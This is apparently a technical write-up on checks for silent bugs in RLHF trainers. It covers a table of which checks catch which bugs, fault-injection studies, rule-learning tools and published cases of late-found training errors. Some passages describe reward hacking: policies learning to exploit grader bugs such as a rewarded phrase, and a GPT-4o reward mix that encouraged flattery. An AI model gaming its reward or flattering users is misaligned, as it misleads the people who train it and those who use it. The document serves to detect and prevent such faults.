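Every check misses some bugs. Reading samples, for example, can expose a fault that no one thought to measure, but it won't reveal a loss that is averaged the wrong way. The table shows which of six groups of checks catch each of ten kinds of bug. Known-answer tests include replays of recorded data and runs with a toy reward. First-batch checks include the entropy comparison and the second-step check. Curves include everything an engineer plots during the run, such as KL, clip fraction, and reward against KL.

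"Caught" means the check should expose almost every bug of that kind, "sometimes" means it exposes some forms, and "missed" means the bug rarely changes what the check measures. The 12 starred cells are based on a published case or measurement, and the other 48 are based on reasoning about what each check computes.

| Bug | Reward-model tests | Known-answer tests | First-batch checks | Engine comparison | Curves | Reading samples |
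|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward has the wrong sign | Caught | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Caught* |
| KL penalty or policy loss has the wrong sign | Missed | Caught | Sometimes | Missed | Caught | Sometimes |
| Score read at the wrong token | Caught | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Completion mask wrong | Missed | Caught | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
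| Trainer's log-probabilities wrong | Missed | Sometimes* | Caught* | Sometimes | Sometimes | Missed |
| Engines disagree, or one has old weights | Missed | Missed | Sometimes* | Caught* | Sometimes* | Missed |
| Loss averaged or weighted wrongly | Missed | Caught* | Missed | Missed | Sometimes* | Missed |
| Optimiser settings wrong | Missed | Sometimes* | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes* | Missed |
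| Prompt template or truncation wrong | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes | Caught |
| Reward measures the wrong thing | Sometimes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes* | Sometimes* |

"Caught" doesn't mean caught in time, as OpenAI's 2019 sign flip showed.

The two sign errors have separate rows because different checks catch them. A toy reward replaces the reward model, so it catches a sign error in the trainer but not one in the reward model. The second-step check catches a flipped policy loss but not a flipped KL penalty, because the penalty is zero on the first batch, when the policy still equals the reference model.

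First-batch checks catch a completion mask of all zeros, because the gradient is then zero, but they miss a mask that leaves out only the EOS token. They catch errors in the trainer's log-probabilities only if they include the entropy comparison.

First-batch checks reveal a disagreement between the generation and training engines only if the trainer uses the generation engine's own log-probabilities. Training curves can stay normal for a long time, as the update KL did in the vLLM run that Zhong and colleagues compared with VeXact.

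No check reliably catches the wrong optimiser settings. A replay exposed the difference in Adam only because the two programs ran on different frameworks. The last row has no "caught" entry either, because we can't calculate whether a reward measures what people want.

### What fault injection shows about curves

The table has no figures for how often "sometimes" is. Researchers can measure this by putting known faults into working code and counting how many each check finds.

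In the control-task experiments by Gou and Lu, some faults passed the learning-curve checks even when they affected every value. On Pendulum, the threshold on the curve caught 9 of 21 faults at this level, mostly ones that replaced data with zeros or with data from another simulator. Six faults passed both the threshold and the comparison with ten clean runs in all three seeds:

- rounding the observations to 16 bits
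- rounding the rewards to 16 bits
- replacing each reward with the one from the previous step
- rounding the last observation of an episode
- replacing that observation with one from another simulator
- recording a time limit as a true end of the episode

Gou and Lu's alternative was a step ledger, in which one program recorded what each simulator received and returned, and another recorded what the trainer sent and received. Comparing the two records step by step detected the fault in all 585 faulty runs across three tasks and identified the first wrong value and its field. The comparison raised no alarm in 81 runs without such a fault. On Pendulum, the ledger increased training time by a median of 3%.

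The perfect detection rate follows from Gou and Lu's definition of a fault as any difference between the two sides. The low overhead and absence of false alarms are more informative. However, the ledger records nothing about errors inside the simulator.

The same idea also works well for RLHF, where responses pass from the generation engine to the reward model and then to the trainer. Each program can record the response's identifier, token ids, log-probabilities, score and weight version. Comparing the records would expose rewards returned in the wrong order, text that the trainer tokenised again, and responses that lost their last tokens. For the Reddit run, token ids and log-probabilities at four bytes each take about 0.2 megabytes per batch, or 0.4 gigabytes for all 1,950 batches. A reward model that computes the wrong score would still pass, because it and the trainer would record the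 same wrong number.

In the study closest to RLHF, Zhang and colleagues injected faults into OpenRLHF, an open-source RLHF trainer. Their detector flagged 79% of the runs with blatant faults and 59% of those with subtle ones. It did worst on blatant faults in credit assignment, such as noisy advantages or wrong value estimates, and flagged only 48% of them. Of the injected faults, these are probably the most similar to bugs in advantage code.

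The detector's precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 99.6%, but this is a poor guide to how often it flags healthy runs, because the benchmark had 768 faulty runs and only 11 healthy ones. The detector caught 79% of the 320 runs with blatant faults, which is 252 correct alarms, so a precision of 99.6% implies one false alarm. One false alarm in 11 healthy runs is a rate of 9%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 41%. At 9%, if one real run in ten were faulty, only about half of the alarms would be correct.

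Zhang and colleagues also let a language model change the settings of faulty runs. The anomaly score improved in 46% of cases, but the median score got about 6% worse. Such an alarm is therefore more useful for alerting an engineer than for starting an automatic repair.

These rates can't go directly into the table because the fault types they cover are mostly symptoms. The table needs rates from a benchmark of actual coding errors in an RLHF trainer, such as a shifted mask or a loss averaged the wrong way, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gou and Lu provide one.

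### Why tests of the model reach few real bugs

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) combines 18 checks that test a model on a single batch before training starts. Gwardys froze the tool, then tried it on 191 models from families it had not been tuned on. It found 78% of 2,561 injected bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that followed 100 training steps and 22% for the common check that a model can overfit one batch. It also reported a failure on 11 of the healthy models (6%). The median run of all the checks takes about one second.

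Results on real bugs were much less encouraging. Gwardys examined 18 silent training errors from a public collection and judged that such a tool could detect only 3. The other 15 included data lost in transfers between GPUs, faults in distributed training, compiler bugs, and data loaders that all used the same random seed. Gwardys reproduced two of the three detectable bugs, and the tool gave warnings for both.

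The gap between 78% and 3 in 18 exists mainly because Gwardys injected bugs into the model, its loss or its optimiser, while most of the real bugs were in the surrounding code. The gap is probably wider in RLHF, because the policy and the reward model usually have standard architectures and most of the new code is in the training loop.

Such tools are still worth running on a reward model. One of Gwardys's checks replaces one item in a batch and tests whether the outputs for the others change. It found an image model in the timm library whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch. Another check found three Hugging Face language models that ignored the attention mask, so padding changed their predictions. In a reward model, either bug would make a response's score depend on how the trainer formed the batch.

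The weak result for overfitting one batch suggests that toy runs can miss bugs too. On Gwardys's first set of 103 models, that test caught 89% of the bugs that set the learning rate to zero but none of those that ignored the attention mask. The loss can fall despite many bugs. A run with a toy reward is a much stricter test if the engineer checks the final probability against the exact answer, instead of checking only that the reward went up.

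### Learning rules from correct runs

Gwardys took the collection from *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Their tool, TrainCheck, learns rules from programs that work. It records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser, generates candidate rules that fit the records, and identifies the conditions under which each rule holds. For example, a rule might require that an optimiser step change the model's parameters, or that copies of a layer on different GPUs be identical unless the program splits that layer between them.

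Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. For 10 of those 18, the rule that TrainCheck found broken pointed to the exact cause. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught 2 errors in total, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning.

TrainCheck missed two errors: a trainer that stopped early because it had miscounted its steps, and a checkpoint function that saved corrupted weights. The tool doesn't track ordinary Python numbers or variables local to a function, so it had no record of either error.

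On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. If this rate is the share of rules that a correct program breaks, a run with 100 rules could raise one or two false alarms even at the lower rate. An engineer may also have to sort through a long report. In one case, using rules learned from a single, quite different program, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Most of the 52 pointed to the same fault, an optimiser that held the wrong parameters.

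With 100 rules, TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2%, although two toy programs took 1.4 and 1.6 times as long. It doesn't work with code compiled by `torch.compile`. Because it stores tensors as hashes, it can check whether two tensors are equal but not whether they are nearly equal.

None of the 20 errors came from an RLHF trainer, so the rate of 18 in 20 is not an estimate for RLHF. The method should carry over best to faults that break an exact equality or stop an update, and engineers can write the most useful rules by hand:

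- The reference model's weights never change.
- Every optimiser step changes the policy's weights, unless the learning rate is zero.
- After a transfer, the generation engine's weights match the trainer's, allowing for any change of number format.
- The mask's sum equals the number of tokens the policy generated.

A rule that checks whether values are equal can't detect a wrong formula that is applied consistently. If the example programs all average the loss incorrectly, TrainCheck will learn to treat the error as normal.

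### Bugs that pass most checks

Errors shared by the code and its test are the hardest to find by comparing their results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. Of these, 74% were more than three years old, and comparing results between a CPU and a GPU would have missed 96%. Not all such bugs would affect training, since silent bugs also include wrong messages and slow code. The result still shows that running the same program on different hardware can miss most silent bugs. Checking against answers worked out by hand is safer because those answers don't depend on the library.

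A gradient bias can be smaller than the noise in every batch and still have a larger effect over the whole run. Noise partly cancels across steps, so its total effect grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the bias is a twentieth of the noise in one step, their total effects are equal after 400 steps. After 1,950 steps, the bias has had more than twice the effect of the noise. *TTrace* (2025) gives an example from distributed training in which a faulty program's loss and gradient norm stayed close to those of a correct one for many steps. *TTrace* instead compares intermediate values with a reference and calculates how much they could differ from rounding alone.

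A check can also miss a fault that only rare data triggers. If a fault affects one prompt in 1,000, a first batch of 512 prompts has a 40% chance of containing it. At one in 10,000, the chance is 5%. The test input can also be too simple. Jiang and colleagues describe an input processor for the Pixtral model that returned only the first item of every batch, so a test with one item would have passed. For these faults, a quick assertion that runs on every batch, such as comparing input and output counts, is better than a thorough test that runs once.

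Checks run only at the start of training miss errors that begin later. In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases, which involved PyTorch's compiler, the model stopped updating after an iteration that ran a forward pass without a backward pass. RLHF trainers routinely run forward-only passes to compute log-probabilities. Hardware can also start to fail during a run. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulates such failures by intermittently corrupting matrix multiplications on a GPU, at rates above those reported for large training systems. Repeating the first-batch comparison every 100 steps would find a persistent fault after 50 steps on average, but catching an intermittent one may require a check at every step.

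A reward that measures the wrong thing can pass the checks because every component works as designed. Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes from a review of many studies that, when a program computes the reward, whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers at random. A correct answer still earns 0.95 more than a wrong one on average, so the policy learns to answer correctly. Now suppose the grader instead accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. The phrase may appear in only one response in 10,000 at first, but every response that contains it gets the full reward, so the policy can learn to use it.

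*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for exploitable grader bugs before training. Its examples include a grader that accepts the first number in a response and one that takes printed text as evidence that a program works. In its small experiments, simple search could reliably find responses that exploited such bugs. For a learned reward model, the equivalent is to sample from the starting policy, perhaps 1,000 responses to each of 20 prompts, and read the highest-scoring ones. This search misses exploits that the starting policy almost never produces.

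### How training compensates for a bug

Many bugs don't stop a policy from improving, because the optimiser compensates for them. The only symptom is a worse final model, which nobody recognises as worse without a correct run to compare it with.

Suppose a bug assigns a share *q* of the rewards to random responses. A random reward has no connection to the response it trains, so its average contribution to the policy gradient is zero. The average gradient becomes

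(1 − q) × the correct gradient

With 20% of the rewards shuffled, the expected gradient still points in the right direction. The signal is 80% as large while the noise stays about the same, so the run needs about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many responses to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. If the bug instead reverses the sign of a fraction q = 0.2 of the rewards, the signal is 1 − 2q = 0.6 times as large, and the run needs about 2.8 times as many responses. In both cases the reward curve still rises, but more slowly.

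Adam can hide an error in scale, because a bug that halves every gradient leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. Plain gradient descent is therefore better for testing the loss code, since halving the gradient halves the step.

An adaptive KL penalty can hide a measurement error. Suppose the code counts only half of each response's KL, and a controller adjusts β to hold the measured KL at 6 nats. The controller will let the policy drift until the true KL is about 12 nats, but the logged KL will settle at 6, as it would in a correct run. A separate script that computes KL from saved responses would expose the error.

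Compensation also explains why Gou and Lu's policies could learn when every reward arrived one step late. Each action still received credit for all the rewards it could affect, except the final one. It also received the previous action's reward, which it couldn't influence. RLHF with a single score per response is much less tolerant of this bug. If the code puts the score one position late, it falls on padding and the policy may never receive it.

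### Errors that developers found late

Published accounts of real runs show how people find such errors in practice.

| Run | Error | How people found it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment, 2019 | Reward and KL penalty with reversed signs | From the model's text | After the run had finished |
| BLOOM-176B, 2022 | Gradient clipping on only one GPU for some layers | By chance, while investigating another error | After 10 days |
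| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A mix of reward signals that encouraged flattery | From the model's behaviour in use | Within three days of release |
| OpenAI's "goblin" habit | A personality reward that favoured certain words | User complaints, then word counts | After the release of GPT-5.1 |

Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. To save memory, the training software split most layers across several GPUs, but it kept a full copy of the small LayerNorm layers on each one. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug clipped the gradients on only the first GPU, so they slowly diverged while the loss looked normal. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and found that merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations and by 4.7% after 4,000.

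In the same reproduction, TrainCheck reported the difference in the third iteration, one iteration after the clipping first took effect. Comparing hashes of the copies would also detect such a difference in any RLHF trainer that splits models this way. Accounts of the repair time differ. The paper gives 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem, and also 9 days to merge the weights and limit the damage, while the slides by Jiang and colleagues give 4 days to diagnose and fix it.

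Developers don't always notice an abnormal loss curve quickly. The loss curve for BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed. That run also mistakenly applied weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, to every parameter.

These cases can't show how common such errors are. Developers can disclose only the errors they found, and they are least likely to find those that made a model slightly worse.

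### The smallest useful set of checks

Eight of the ten kinds of bug in the table have at least one check that should reliably catch them. Four pieces of work cover all eight, counting the engine comparison and the first-batch checks as one because they can share a batch. The times for writing tests and reading samples are rough estimates.

| Work | Bugs it should catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score 200 human comparisons and 12 obvious pairs with the trainer's own scoring function, and print the token at the scoring position | Wrong reward sign, score at the wrong token | Minutes on one GPU, plus an hour or two to write the pairs |
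| Test the log-probabilities, mask, advantages, KL penalty and loss against hand-worked answers | Wrong sign in the penalty or loss, wrong mask, wrong averaging | Seconds to run, about a day to write |
| Score one batch in both engines, update once and score it again | Wrong log-probabilities, disagreement between engines, old weights | A few extra passes over one batch |
| Read 60 responses with their prompts and special tokens visible | Wrong template or truncation, and some faults in the reward | Half an hour per reading |

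Removing any of the four would leave at least one kind of bug without a reliable check. Reading takes the most time. The 26 readings suggested for the Reddit run would take about 13 hours, though an engineer can shorten the later ones if little has changed.

Curves are not in this set because they catch no kind of bug that the other checks miss. They are still worth keeping because they add almost no overhead and can trigger an alarm at night. To catch faults that start later or affect rare data, the engineer should add assertions on every batch and repeat the engine comparison every 100 steps and after every restart. TrainCheck's typical overhead of less than 2% and the step ledger's 3% suggest that such continuous checks are practical, although neither figure comes from an RLHF run.

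The two remaining kinds of bug take more work to catch. The best test of optimiser settings is a replay against a program in a different framework, which can take days to build. Catching a reward that measures the wrong thing requires both a judge that the policy was not trained against and people who compare some of the responses with their prompts.

A team with only an hour should start with the comparison pairs and the single-batch test. These use the run's actual models and data, and nobody has to work out the right answers by hand.
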